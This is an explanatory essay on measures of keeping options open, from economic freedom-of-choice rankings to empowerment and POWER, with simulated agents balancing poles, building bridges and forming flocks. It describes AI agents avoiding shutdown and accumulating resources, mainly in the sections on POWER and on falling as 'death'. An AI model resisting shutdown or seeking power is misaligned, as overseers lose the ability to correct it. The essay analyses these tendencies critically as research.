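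Foster also weakens the axioms in turn to find out which one forces counting. If a second option need not add freedom, the only new possibility is a ranking in which all menus are equal. If, in addition, independence covers adding options but not removing them, the possible rankings are those that count options only up to some number $k$. All of these rankings still ignore what the options are, so anonymity is the axiom that forces counting. An agent scored by a capped ranking would have no reason to gather more than $k$ options.

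### The worth of the options

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued that a person's freedom depends on the value of their options as well as the number. In an example Foster bases on Sen's work, one menu contains a "great", a "terrific" and a "wonderful" option, and another contains a "bad", an "awful" and a "dismal" one. Counting options ranks the two menus equally, although everybody would prefer any option on the first to any option on the second.

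The simplest way to include value is to score each menu by its best option, as standard economic theory does. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, points out that on this view a person would be exactly as well off if every option except the one they were going to choose disappeared. Sen doubts this and compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Neither eats, but only the first could have eaten. He therefore suggests describing an outcome as "choosing $x$ from menu $S$" and not just as "$x$".

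On this view options matter in themselves, but an agent gets their value only by choosing among them, so one that kept its options open forever would get none. Caring about freedom for its own sake therefore doesn't have to mean caring about how many options are available, as an empowerment-maximising agent does.

Other economists have combined the quality of options with their number. Foster describes two rankings that Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu studied in 1993. One compares the best options first and uses the number of options only to break ties. The other compares the number first and uses quality to break ties, so it ranks two dreadful jobs above one good one. The first ranking is close to the original advice of Klyubin and colleagues to keep your options open when everything else is equal. The second is closer to how an agent behaves when empowerment is its only goal.

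It may be impossible to satisfy every intuition about the intrinsic value of choice. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* lists five conditions that seem to follow if choice has such value, and argues that they cannot all hold. Three of them are that a single option offers no valuable choice, that adding an option never reduces the value, and that adding an option does not increase the value if any rational person must like it less than one already available. For example, reasonable people may disagree about which of two mediocre jobs is better, so a choice between them has some value, and adding a wonderful job should not lower it. But the wonderful job alone offers no valuable choice, and adding the two mediocre jobs, which nobody would take, seems to add none. The same three jobs therefore seem both to offer valuable choice and to offer none.

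### Tastes you might have later

A person who knows exactly what they will want has no practical use for a second option. Foster gives the example of Jill, a new graduate for whom it is useful to have both teaching and civil engineering as options because she isn't sure which she will prefer.

Kreps (1979) made this idea precise in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. He considered a person who ranks menus now and will choose an option from one of them later. The ranking is transitive, covers every pair of menus, and meets two further conditions. First, a menu is at least as good as any part of it. Second, if adding the options in $B$ to menu $A$ brings no improvement, adding them still brings none after $A$ has gained some other options $C$. For instance, if adding a blue bus to a menu containing only a red bus brings no improvement, neither does adding it to a menu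 containing a red bus and a train.

Anonymity is not on this list. Kreps also allows a combined menu to be strictly better than either of the two menus it joins, as with Jill's two careers. Scoring a menu by its best option rules this out, because the best option on the combined menu must already be on one of the two.

Kreps showed that anyone whose ranking of finite menus meets these conditions behaves as if they were scoring each menu by

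$$V(A) = \sum_{s} \max_{x \in A} U(x,s)$$

Here $s$ is a taste the person might have later, and $U(x,s)$ is the value of option $x$ under that taste, weighted by how much that taste matters to the decision. For each possible taste, we find the value of the best option on the menu, and we add up these values.

Suppose our commuter is equally likely to be in a hurry tomorrow or to want a pleasant ride. The worth of each option before weighting is:

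| | In a hurry | Wants a pleasant ride |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 10 | 3 |
| Red bus | 4 | 8 |
| Blue bus | 4 | 8 |

The two buses are worth $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 8 = 6$. The train and the red bus are worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 8 = 9$, although this is also a menu of two. Adding the blue bus to it leaves the value at 9. The train alone is worth 6.5, which is more than the two buses. Counting options would give each pair 1 bit and the train alone 0 bits.

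We cannot tell from the formula how likely each taste is, because a taste with half the probability and twice the intensity contributes the same amount. Different lists of tastes can also produce the same ranking. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) showed in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* that the list of possible future preferences is essentially unique when a richer set of menus is considered. They also allow a person to prefer commitment, which neither counting nor Kreps's first condition permits. For example, someone on a diet may choose a restaurant because it serves no dessert.

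Some menus of options can be compared without knowing how probable each future taste is. Foster describes Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films who wants dancing on some nights and fights on others. Her dance-loving taste ranks four films $w, x, y, z$ from best to worst, and her fight-loving taste ranks them in the opposite order. The menu $\{w,z\}$ is still better than $\{x,y\}$ on every night, because it contains the favourite film of each taste. But if Kamala might have any taste, we can say only that a menu is better than any smaller menu contained in it.

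Foster reports that Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995 to assign probabilities to possible tastes and average over them, and that if every ordering of the options is equally likely, the average can reduce to counting. This is perhaps the best defence of empowerment, because counting is reasonable for an agent that knows nothing about what it will want. But equal likelihood is an extreme assumption. It implies that the train is equally likely to rank above both buses, between them or below both, which is unreasonable for anyone who knows that the colour of a bus rarely matters.

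An agent that knows nothing about what its options are worth must still decide how much to value each extra one. Suppose each option's worth is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent will learn these values before it chooses. The best of $k$ options is then worth $k/(k+1)$ on average.

| Number of options | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment in bits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
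| Average worth of the best option | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

Both measures rank the menus by size, but they can rank gambles differently. Suppose an agent can have four options for certain or toss a coin for either one option or 64. The coin toss gives 3 bits of empowerment on average, and the four certain options give 2, so an agent that greedily maximises empowerment would take the gamble. An agent that maximises the expected value of its eventual choice would refuse, because the gamble is worth 0.74 on average and the four certain options are worth 0.80.

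Measuring options by preferences, unlike counting them, can miss a loss of freedom when people adapt to it. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, describes Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans medical education, and Bob comes to prefer farming. A ranking based on his new preferences implies that he lost no freedom, since his favourite job is still available. Some economists would use the preferences it would be reasonable for Bob to have, but it is hard to agree on what those are. Costella thinks actual preferences are enough if we use them to judge how much an option helps a person express their values, including by turning it down. Kreps's formula can also register Bob's loss if the tastes he might have later still include wanting to be a doctor.

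### POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* applies the idea of unknown future tastes to Markov decision processes. A taste becomes a reward function $R$, which assigns a number to each state, and the best item on the menu becomes the best policy for that reward. The value of a state under that policy is its *optimal value*, $V^*_R$. POWER averages this value over many possible reward functions:

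$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the present state, because the agent cannot change which state it is already in. The fraction in front turns a discounted sum into an average per step, which stops the score from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose again that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that can never leave its room has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of one room. If it can also move to a second room and stay there, it can settle in the better of the two, and its POWER is 2/3. If it can visit the second room but has to come back at the next step, it can spend only half its time there, and its POWER is about 0.58 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Empowerment is 1 bit in both two-room cases, whatever the horizon, because the robot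 can end up in either room.

Empowerment can also depend on an arbitrary choice of horizon. If a robot must return to the lobby after each visit to one of three rooms, its empowerment in the lobby is 1.58 bits at every odd horizon and 0 bits at every even one. POWER uses a discount factor instead of a horizon, and it converges as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Empowerment measured only over the final destination also misses choices along the route. Suppose a traveller stops at one of two towns for lunch and one of two others for the night. In one country the lunch stop determines the night stop, while in another the traveller can combine them freely. Empowerment over the final destination is the same in both countries, because each journey can end in two places. But if each stop has a random value between 0 and 1, the best route has an expected total value of 1.33 with free combinations and 1.23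 without them. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* notes that empowerment could capture this difference by counting whole routes.

POWER is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on which reward functions we average over. If every reward function in the collection gives reward only for being switched off, being switched off has the highest POWER. Any general claim about power therefore has to hold across many collections of reward functions.

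### Why most rewards favour open options

The main results in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* rely on symmetries in the environment. They do not assume that machines have human instincts, although some sceptics had argued that the fear of power-seeking machines comes from attributing such instincts to them.

Suppose a robot must choose between two equally long corridors. The left one leads to a single room, the right one leads to a choice of two, and the robot will stay forever in the room it enters. The three rooms have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the corridors have none, and we don't know which room has which reward. There are six ways to place the rewards. The 3 is on the left in two of them and on the right in four, so going right is optimal in twice as many cases.

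The general proof starts with any placement in which left is best and swaps the left room's reward with that of one particular room on the right, which makes right best. Different placements that favour left become different placements that favour right, so those favouring left can never outnumber those favouring right.

The proposition on keeping options open extends this to larger worlds. Each policy has a record of how much discounted time the agent will spend in each state. The proposition requires that the records available after going right contain a copy of those available after going left, once certain pairs of states have swapped labels. It also requires that, from the fork, the agent can reach the states on each side only by going that way. Then, for any reward function and any discount factor, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour right as favour left, which is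 what the paper means by "most". Similarly, if the agent cannot return to the fork after going left, going right leads to at least as much POWER for most collections of rewards.

Exact copies are rare in practice. If the right corridor were one step longer, the discounted times would no longer match. A second theorem avoids much of this difficulty by setting $\gamma$ to 1, so that the agent cares only about its long-run average reward and delays along the way do not matter. It compares the patterns the agent could settle into, such as staying in one room. If one set of patterns contains a copy of another, and the two share no states with the remaining patterns, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set.

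An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, while an agent that stays on can usually reach many others. So for most reward functions, the agent does best in the long run by avoiding shutdown. The paper illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, where the game ends if a ghost catches the player. Most reward functions on the game's states are unrelated to its normal score, but most still make it optimal to avoid dying immediately.

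### Limits of the theorems

These results concern agents with ordinary rewards. An agent told to maximise POWER would sometimes act differently, as a small counterexample in the paper shows. Going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, from which the agent can reach three final states, while going north-east leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, from which it can reach only two of them. A POWER-maximising agent would always go north. But when rewards are random, north is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour to the two final states that can also be reached by going north-east.

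A far-sighted POWER-maximising agent might also have little reason to move at all in a world where every move is easy to undo. If two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

POWER also assumes perfect play. In the paper's lottery example, some policy would have you buy the winning ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that you have the power to win. A revised definition therefore replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows about. In an example with five final states and an enormous number of actions, an agent that acts at random can expect an average reward of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the states, and to 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. Empowerment has the same limitation, since channel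 capacity includes action sequences that the agent might never discover.

The word "most" is also open to criticism because it counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although designers don't choose rewards at random. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges this but argues that it may still be hard to specify a reward that avoids bad forms of power-seeking. That is plausible, but the theorems don't establish it. They also cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and trained systems are rarely optimal.

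Later work has tried to relax these assumptions and to test how much follows from them. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli no longer require agents to behave optimally. They assume only a decision procedure that can be directed at different outcomes by changing a parameter, and they show that many such procedures have similar tendencies. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds that agents with random desires do lean towards choices that leave them more options later, but thinks this is at best weak support for predictions of catastrophe.

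### From options to resources

An agent that values options for the sake of other goals has reasons to be active, because money is useful for many purposes and being locked up interferes with most of them. The danger is therefore almost the opposite of paralysis. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* conjectures that when the discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The paper's theorems don't prove this, but they do support the prediction that such an agent would usually resist being switched off if it could.

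The agent also uses the options it has kept. In the fork example, the robot goes right because there are two rooms there, then enters the better one and gives up the other. The theorem for $\gamma = 1$ implies that most rewards do not make it optimal to idle forever in any particular spot, such as the centre of a room. A given reward may still lead the robot to stop somewhere, but because that place gives the highest reward. A robot that maximised the number of rooms within reach would instead stop at the junction between them.

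## What do option-maximising agents do in simple environments?

In mazes, agents that maximise empowerment favour central places. In other environments, the same objective has led simulated agents to balance poles, ride a bicycle and build a bridge over lava without being rewarded for doing so.

### Mazes and boxes

Klyubin and colleagues calculated the empowerment of every cell in a 10-by-10 maze. The agent could stay or move in four directions, and it sensed its own position. At horizon 1, scores ranged from 1 bit in a dead end, where the agent can only stay or leave, to 2.32 bits in cells where no wall blocks its way. At horizon 5, they ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which means the agent could reach 11 cells from the lowest-scoring cell and 46 from the highest-scoring one. At horizon 10, they ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and the agent could reach 85 of the 100 cells from the highest-scoring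 cell.

Cells with high 10-step empowerment tended to have a short average walking distance to all the other cells in the maze. The walls matter more than the position on the map, so a cell in the middle of the square would still score badly if it lay at the end of a long blind alley.

Klyubin and colleagues also placed a box on an endless grid. Without the box, an agent could reach 61 cells in five steps from any starting cell, so every cell would have the same 5-step empowerment of 5.93 bits. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could sense where the box was.

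| | Agent senses only its own position | Agent also senses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box |
| Pushable box | 5.93 bits everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, higher near the box |

An agent standing next to a fixed box can reach 58 cells instead of 61. It cannot enter the box's own cell, and the detour to the two farthest cells directly behind the box takes too many steps. Sensing the box makes no difference, because the box stays in the same place whatever the agent does.

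If the agent can push the box but not sense it, the box doesn't affect the scores because it never blocks the agent. Once the agent can sense the box, the box's position also counts as something it can control. For example, an agent beside the box can end where it started with the box untouched or pushed one or two cells away, and each of these is a different outcome. The highest score, 7.79 bits, corresponds to 221 combinations of agent and box positions.

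Klyubin and colleagues did not have to program any interest in boxes, but their choice of the agent's sensors alone determined whether the pushable box was worth approaching. A greedy agent would approach it only from nearby, because a box more than five cells away has no effect on 5-step empowerment.

### Central places

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *On Preferred States of Agents*, investigated why such a short-sighted measure picks out sensible places. They compared it with *closeness centrality*, a measure from graph theory:

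$$C(s) = \frac{g-1}{\sum_{s'} d(s,s')}$$

Here $g$ is the number of states and $d(s,s')$ is the number of steps from $s$ to $s'$. In the earlier five-cell corridor, the distances from the middle cell to the other four add up to 6, so its closeness is 4/6, or about 0.67. The distances from an end cell add up to 10, so its closeness is 4/10, or 0.4. Computing closeness requires a map of the whole world, while computing $n$-step empowerment requires knowing only what lies within $n$ steps.

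Anthony and colleagues compared empowerment with centrality in the box world, represented as a graph of 419,121 states, and in an artificial network of 400,000 nodes, a few of which have far more links than the rest. They report a strong correlation in both, but show it only in plots and give no coefficient. In the network, even 2-step empowerment tracked centrality well among the most central nodes.

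The correlation breaks down if the horizon is too short or too long. With a short horizon in the box world, all positions from which the agent cannot reach the box in time have the same empowerment, although some are more central. With a long horizon in the network, the agent can get almost anywhere from the best-connected nodes, so their scores reach a ceiling and no longer distinguish between them. Anthony and colleagues suggest starting with the shortest horizon and lengthening it until differences appear. This rule is reasonable, but the first differences to appear may not be the important ones.

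*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) notes that a goalkeeper who knows nothing about the penalty taker stands in the middle of the goal. Similarly, an agent in a central state has a short expected journey to a goal picked at random. This is a good reason to wait there if the agent will eventually be given a goal, all goals are about equally likely, and all moves take the same effort.

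Empowerment can also be high in places that are useful for reasons other than being central. Jung and colleagues computed 3-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a 5-by-5 grid, with a passenger waiting at one of four stops. The scores were generally high in the middle and low in the corners. They also rose around the passenger's stop, because picking someone up is an extra way to change the world. Once the passenger was in the car, the scores rose around the destination. A taxi driver has to visit both places. Jung and colleagues only mapped the scores and did not run a taxi that followed them. Part of the rise at the destination came from a simulation rule that moves the taxi back to the centre after each delivery.

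### Balancing without a task reward

Jung and colleagues ran agents on three balancing tasks. The simplest used a pole attached at one end to a motor. The pole started out hanging down, and the motor could supply only about half the torque needed to hold it out horizontally, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. The agent followed the greedy rule with a horizon of three steps and five possible motor settings, which gives 125 action sequences. It swung the pole up and kept it upright for the rest of the 20-second run. Its movements were close to those of an optimal controller programmed to reach the upright position as fast as possible.

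The upright position scores highest because small pushes there have large effects. Suppose a push starts a frictionless, one-metre pendulum moving at 0.1 radians per second. If the pendulum is hanging down, gravity pulls it back, so it is 1.8 degrees from its starting point after half a second and back at the bottom after a full second. If it is upright, gravity carries it further over, so it has moved 4.2 degrees after half a second and 21 degrees after a full second. Different pushes therefore lead to clearly different results from the top, while from the bottom the results are close together and noise can hide the differences.

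In the bicycle task, the agent can fail. A simulated rider can shift their weight or turn the handlebars, and the bicycle counts as fallen once it leans more than 12 degrees. After that, every action leads to the same state, so empowerment is zero. The agent used the greedy rule again and stayed up for 20 seconds from a wide range of the 143 starting conditions that Jung and colleagues tried. In many of the failures, the bicycle was already leaning and falling too fast at the start for any rider to save it.

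Researchers often call a state like this "death". Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so an empowerment-maximising agent has a reason to avoid dying even without a penalty for it, because dying would remove its options. Klyubin and colleagues had already proposed handling a predator in the maze this way, by assuming that all actions have the same effect once the agent has been eaten.

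The agent avoids falling partly because its designer's model specifies that actions stop mattering after a fall. It would avoid any other state where its actions stop mattering, such as being switched off, just as firmly, whether or not that state was harmful.

The hardest task was the acrobot, a two-part pendulum that resembles a gymnast hanging from a high bar, with a motor at the hips and none at the hands. With a horizon of five steps, the agent swung up into a handstand and stayed there. This result needed more help from the designers than the others, because pushing at full strength in either direction is too crude to hold a handstand. Jung and colleagues therefore gave the agent a third action, a ready-made balancing controller that works only very close to the handstand. By maximising empowerment, the agent got close enough to use the controller and selected it, but the fine control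 came from the controller itself.

The designers also adjusted the objective to each task. Jung and colleagues looked informally for the shortest horizon that achieved the desired effect and set the amount of noise by trial and error. With too little noise, nearly every action sequence has a distinct outcome and all states score close to the maximum, while with too much the agent cannot tell the outcomes apart. The agents in these experiments therefore received no task reward, but the designers used knowledge of the task to set the objective.

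In a further experiment, the pendulum agent had to learn the dynamics. It settled into its final behaviour after 3 attempts of 500 steps each. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm with an explicit penalty for not being upright, took between 23 and 165 attempts, depending on how finely it divided up the possible states. Measured by that penalty, the empowerment agent's final performance was somewhat worse. The two agents also differed in more than their objectives. The empowerment agent used a statistical model that generalises from few examples, while RMAX had to visit almost every division of its grid. To make the empowerment agent explore, Jung and colleagues also modified its objective by raising the score of any action whose result was uncertain.

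In all three balancing tasks, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge, the state the designers want is also the state with the most options. If the task were to hold the pole at a slant, or to reach a maze exit in an arbitrary corner, empowerment would take the agent to the wrong place. Balancing the pole is a case of settling, and we call it a success only because we wanted the pole to be upright.

### Empowerment as sensitivity

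The calculation with the two pendulums also applies to other systems. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, show that when an agent's actions are weak, its empowerment depends on how sensitive the system is to them. They replace the true dynamics with a linear approximation around the path the system would take if the agent did nothing. Empowerment in bits is then

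$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{\sum_i \sigma_i = P}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2\left(1 + \rho_i(s)\,\sigma_i\right)$$

The agent divides a total power $P$ among several independent directions of pushing, giving direction $i$ a share $\sigma_i$. The number $\rho_i(s)$ measures how strongly the dynamics amplify a push in that direction. With one direction, the capacity is that of the noisy dial from earlier, with the amplification included.

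For the one-metre pendulum, a push at the top changes the angle after half a second 2.3 times as much as the same push at the bottom, so the signal power is 5.2 times as large. If noise limits the agent's empowerment to 0.5 bits at the bottom, its empowerment at the top is 1.32 bits.

Lyapunov exponents measure how fast small disturbances to a system grow. Tiomkin and colleagues show that one variant of empowerment amounts to these exponents restricted to the directions the agent can control. An empowerment-maximising agent therefore moves towards the states where the system is most sensitive to its actions, and these states are often unstable.

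In the main test, the motor was limited to 1 newton-metre and the horizon was half a second. The agent got the pole to the top in about 13 seconds, then kept it there with very small torques. Each small increase in empowerment led towards the top, even though the whole manoeuvre took about 26 times as long as the horizon. The method also raised a pole on a moving cart and a double pendulum with a motor only at its middle joint.

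Tiomkin and colleagues limited the agent's power because an agent with unlimited force could move the pendulum to any position. They also gave the agent the exact equations of motion. They expect a robot could estimate the local dynamics from data, but they did not test this.

### Causal entropic forces

A proposal from physics produces some of the same behaviour without mentioning actions. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, consider all the paths that a system might take over the next $\tau$ seconds and calculate the entropy of these paths:

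$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B \int \Pr(x(t)\,|\,x(0))\,\ln \Pr(x(t)\,|\,x(0))\;\mathcal{D}x(t)$$

Here $X$ is the present state, $x(t)$ is a path that starts from it, and the integral runs over all such paths. The constant $k_B$ only converts the result into physical units. They then add a force that pushes the system in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest:

$$F(X_0,\tau) = T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\Big|_{X_0}$$

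$T_c$ sets the strength of the force. The path entropy includes variety from any source, while empowerment excludes variety that the agent's actions do not explain. The remote control that brings up random static has an empowerment of 0 bits, but its future screens have very high entropy. In a world without noise, empowerment measures how many states the agent can reach, while the causal entropic force is zero.

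Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems. In the simplest, the force pushed a particle towards the middle of a box, where the paths ahead are most varied because the walls are farthest away. In the next, the force acted on a cart with a pole hanging from it, and the cart swung the pole up and balanced it. They explain that an upright pole can swing to any other angle with little effort. This behaviour required a force strong enough to lift the pole and a $\tau$ longer than the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle.

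Wissner-Gross and Freer make more ambitious claims about the two remaining systems. In one, a large disc knocked a small disc into a narrow tube to release another disc that the large one could not reach directly, which they compare to tool use in chimpanzees and crows. In the other, two discs in separate compartments pulled on both ends of a string at the same time and brought an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that causal entropic forces could be the basis of a general physical model of adaptive behaviour. However, the puzzles are very small, and freeing a trapped disc directly increases the variety of future paths, whereas an animal that uses a tool to get food usually wants one particular outcome.

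*Comment* (2013), a published reply, also questions the mathematics and argues that the force should often be zero. Suppose that time advances in steps and that the noise at each step is the same everywhere, like a coin toss that adds 1 bit of uncertainty. A ten-step path then has 10 bits of entropy wherever it starts, so no direction increases the entropy and the force is zero. The reply adds that in continuous time one can measure the entropy of the paths relative to a reference process, but that Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify one.

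The objection may not apply to the particle in the box, because paths through the walls are impossible and so the noise near a wall is different. It seems more serious for the pole, whose angle has no walls. *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces* (Canessa, 2013) objects more broadly that the link between adaptive behaviour and the diversity of future paths is "only partially true".

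It is also unclear whether such a force exists in nature. Salge and colleagues note that the proposal would have a physical foundation if someone could derive a principle of maximum entropy production from thermodynamics, but that attempts have failed. Tiomkin and colleagues avoid this question with a version in which the agent controls the first push, and they count only the variety due to that push. This version also balanced the pendulum, after about 10 seconds.

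### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

In the experiments so far, the agent mostly looks for a good place in a fixed world. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014), agents can alter the world, which consists of blocks as in the video game Minecraft. An agent can walk, pick up a block, carry one block at a time, put it down or destroy it. With 12 actions and a horizon of 15 steps, there are about 15 million billion action sequences. For each possible action, the agent therefore simulates only 1,000 random sequences from the resulting state, using its model of the world, and counts the different locations where it ends up. It then takes the action with the highest count.

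Salge and colleagues put three kinds of agent into identical worlds, 3 blocks wide, 3 deep and 8 high, with earth in the lowest five layers. After 1,000 turns the worlds looked quite different:

- An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the earth to build staircases to the upper levels. In a typical run its empowerment rose until about turn 700, when it stayed near the top of its staircase.
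- A flying agent cleared away the blocks in the middle, which were only obstacles to it. It often left the corners standing, because clearing them was not worth leaving its central position.
- An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually did nothing. If it dug a hole, it could never get out again.

The inactive agent assigned a high value to the surface because its count of reachable places included those it could reach by digging down. The possibility of digging therefore made the surface more valuable, which gave the agent a reason not to dig.

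The climbing agent also built a bridge. In a small world divided by a stream of lava, it picked up a block at a safe distance, placed it over the lava and crossed to the larger side, typically within 50 turns. Touching lava kills the agent, and its empowerment is then zero because its movement commands do nothing. The agent looked only for the best next state and did not plan the bridge. It succeeded because carrying a block and then placing it over the stream each gave it more options, which raised its score.

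In the last experiment, lava spread across the world from one corner. Most agents put down a block and stood on it, sometimes adding bridges to other blocks. Others dug a hole, closed it above them and dug tunnels, and some stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. None died in about 50 trials. Every trial started the same way, so the strategies differed only because the sampling was random. A few agents ended up on an island one block wide and did nothing further.

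A programmer could have made an agent avoid lava by penalising contact with it. Salge and colleagues argue that it is more interesting that a single objective also led to bridges, staircases and tunnels. This is fair, although the experiments suited the objective well. The agent had a perfect model of a fully predictable world, including how the lava would spread. Salge and colleagues also counted only the agent's location, so its empowerment measured mobility, which was what it needed to escape the lava. If safety had meant staying in one small room, the same agent would probably have dug its way out.

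### Several agents at once

An agent's options can also depend on what other agents do. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) treat other agents' actions as noise in the channel between an agent's actions and its observations. The agent in the earlier example has 1 bit of empowerment because its actions have three times the power of the noise. If a neighbour's movements add interference with twice the power of that noise, the agent's empowerment falls to 0.5 bits. Each agent's best allocation of power therefore depends on how the others allocate theirs, so the calculation adjusts each agent's allocation in turn until no agent could increase its empowerment by changing only its own.

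Shah and colleagues first tested two pendulums with an elastic cord between their tips. Each agent controlled its own motor and tried to maximise its influence over its own angle. When one motor was much stronger, that pendulum usually reached the upright position and held the other down through the cord. When the motors were about equally strong, both pendulums could stand upright, although each generally had less empowerment than a pendulum that dominated its neighbour. When both motors were very weak, neither reached the upright position.

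The objective doesn't reward harming or helping anyone, so the domination and the apparent cooperation both result from the agents' relative strength. Shah and colleagues then changed one agent's goal to maximising the other's empowerment. In many cases, the helped pendulum stood upright when it could not have alone.

A larger experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn towards their neighbours' direction. Without further control, they all ended up moving the same way, and their average empowerment fell as they aligned. When each agent could steer to maximise its influence over its own heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. This is probably because an agent in an aligned flock is like a hanging pendulum, since its neighbours pull it back after every turn, while an agent facing the other way is like an upright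 one. When 99 agents instead maximised the empowerment of a single leader, they aligned with each other and the leader moved in the opposite direction.

Agents that try to keep their options open can form a crowd, a flock or two opposing streams, depending heavily on what they sense. Shah and colleagues contrast the opposing streams with a 2019 experiment by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, in which agents maximised the number of different views they could have in the future. Those agents flew together in the same direction, much like birds. Salge and colleagues describe another case, in which agents that sensed how many others were nearby formed clusters, because an agent on its own would always sense the same thing.

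An agent can also have the explicit goal of reducing another's options. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) proposes this for opponents in video games, which would maximise their own empowerment while minimising the player's. Such an opponent needs no script for blocking doors or cornering the player, because both would reduce what the player can do. The paper also uses a separate measure, *transfer empowerment*, for the influence one agent's actions could have on what another senses.

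## When does an empowerment-maximising agent stop moving?

The agents that swung up poles, built staircases and escaped from lava were all moving towards states with more options. Such an agent settles when no neighbouring state scores higher. If every state has the same score, it is indifferent between them and has no reason to move at all.

### Why a greedy agent stays at a peak

An agent that follows the greedy rule stops moving when it reaches a state that scores higher than any other state it could be in one step later, provided that one of its actions reliably keeps it there. At every step it compares its possible next states and gets the same result, because empowerment depends only on the state. How long the agent has been there, and whether it has ever used its options, make no difference. An agent that sought novelty would eventually leave, because a reward for novelty would shrink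 with each visit.

Using its options would lower the agent's score. In the five-cell corridor at horizon 2, an agent that walks from the middle to one end lowers its score from 2.32 bits to 2 and then to 1.58. An agent that stands in the middle forever therefore scores higher than one that patrols the corridor, and no plan can beat it, however many steps it covers. Better planning can help an agent leave a low peak for a higher one, as with the hall behind the narrow passage, but the agent then stays at the higher peak.

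Rewarding the agent for the influence it actually exerts makes it act, but it may still stay in one place. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot that can earn a high reward by writing random symbols in a notebook, because each symbol it chooses determines what it will later read. Two agents can do the same by exchanging meaningless messages. If one sends any of eight messages at random and the other always echoes it, the sender has 3 bits of influence over the reply. The article calls this kind of behaviour "camping on a toy".

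### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose an objective under which standing still earns nothing. Their *maximum occupancy principle* rewards an agent for the variety of the actions it takes and the states it passes through. The less likely a step was, the more reward it brings. An action that the agent's own policy takes one time in eight earns 3 bits, and an action that it always takes earns 0 bits. The value of a state is the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

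$$V_\pi(s) = \alpha\,H_{\text{action}}(s) + \beta\,H_{\text{next}}(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_\pi(s')\big]$$

Here $H_{\text{action}}(s)$ is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in state $s$, and $H_{\text{next}}(s)$ is the average entropy of the next state $s'$ once the agent has chosen. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each entropy counts. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest value. Under this policy, an action's probability grows exponentially with the value of the states it leads to, so the agent favours actions with more varied futures but sometimes takes the others.

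Empowerment depends on how the agent could act, while occupancy depends on the policy it actually follows. Empowerment also subtracts the unpredictability of outcomes, which occupancy adds if $\beta$ is positive. Kiefer notes that a negative $\beta$ makes occupancy approximate empowerment, though this departs from the spirit of the occupancy principle.

Suppose an agent in the corridor maximises only the variety of its actions ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$), cannot choose to walk into a wall, and has a discount factor very close to 1. Under its best policy, it spends a third of its time in the middle cell, a quarter in each of the cells next to it, and a twelfth in each end cell. It favours the middle because an end cell offers two actions instead of three, but it never stops moving for good. An empowerment-maximising agent with horizon 2 would instead spend all its time in the middle.

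The principle also gives the agent a reason to stay alive. A dead agent has only one action, doing nothing, so its reward is zero from then on. A living agent that chooses equally among three actions receives 1.58 bits per step, which adds up to about 158 bits if $\gamma$ is 0.99. If its energy is low and food is five steps away, it gives up less than 8 bits of variety by walking straight there, so it goes to eat.

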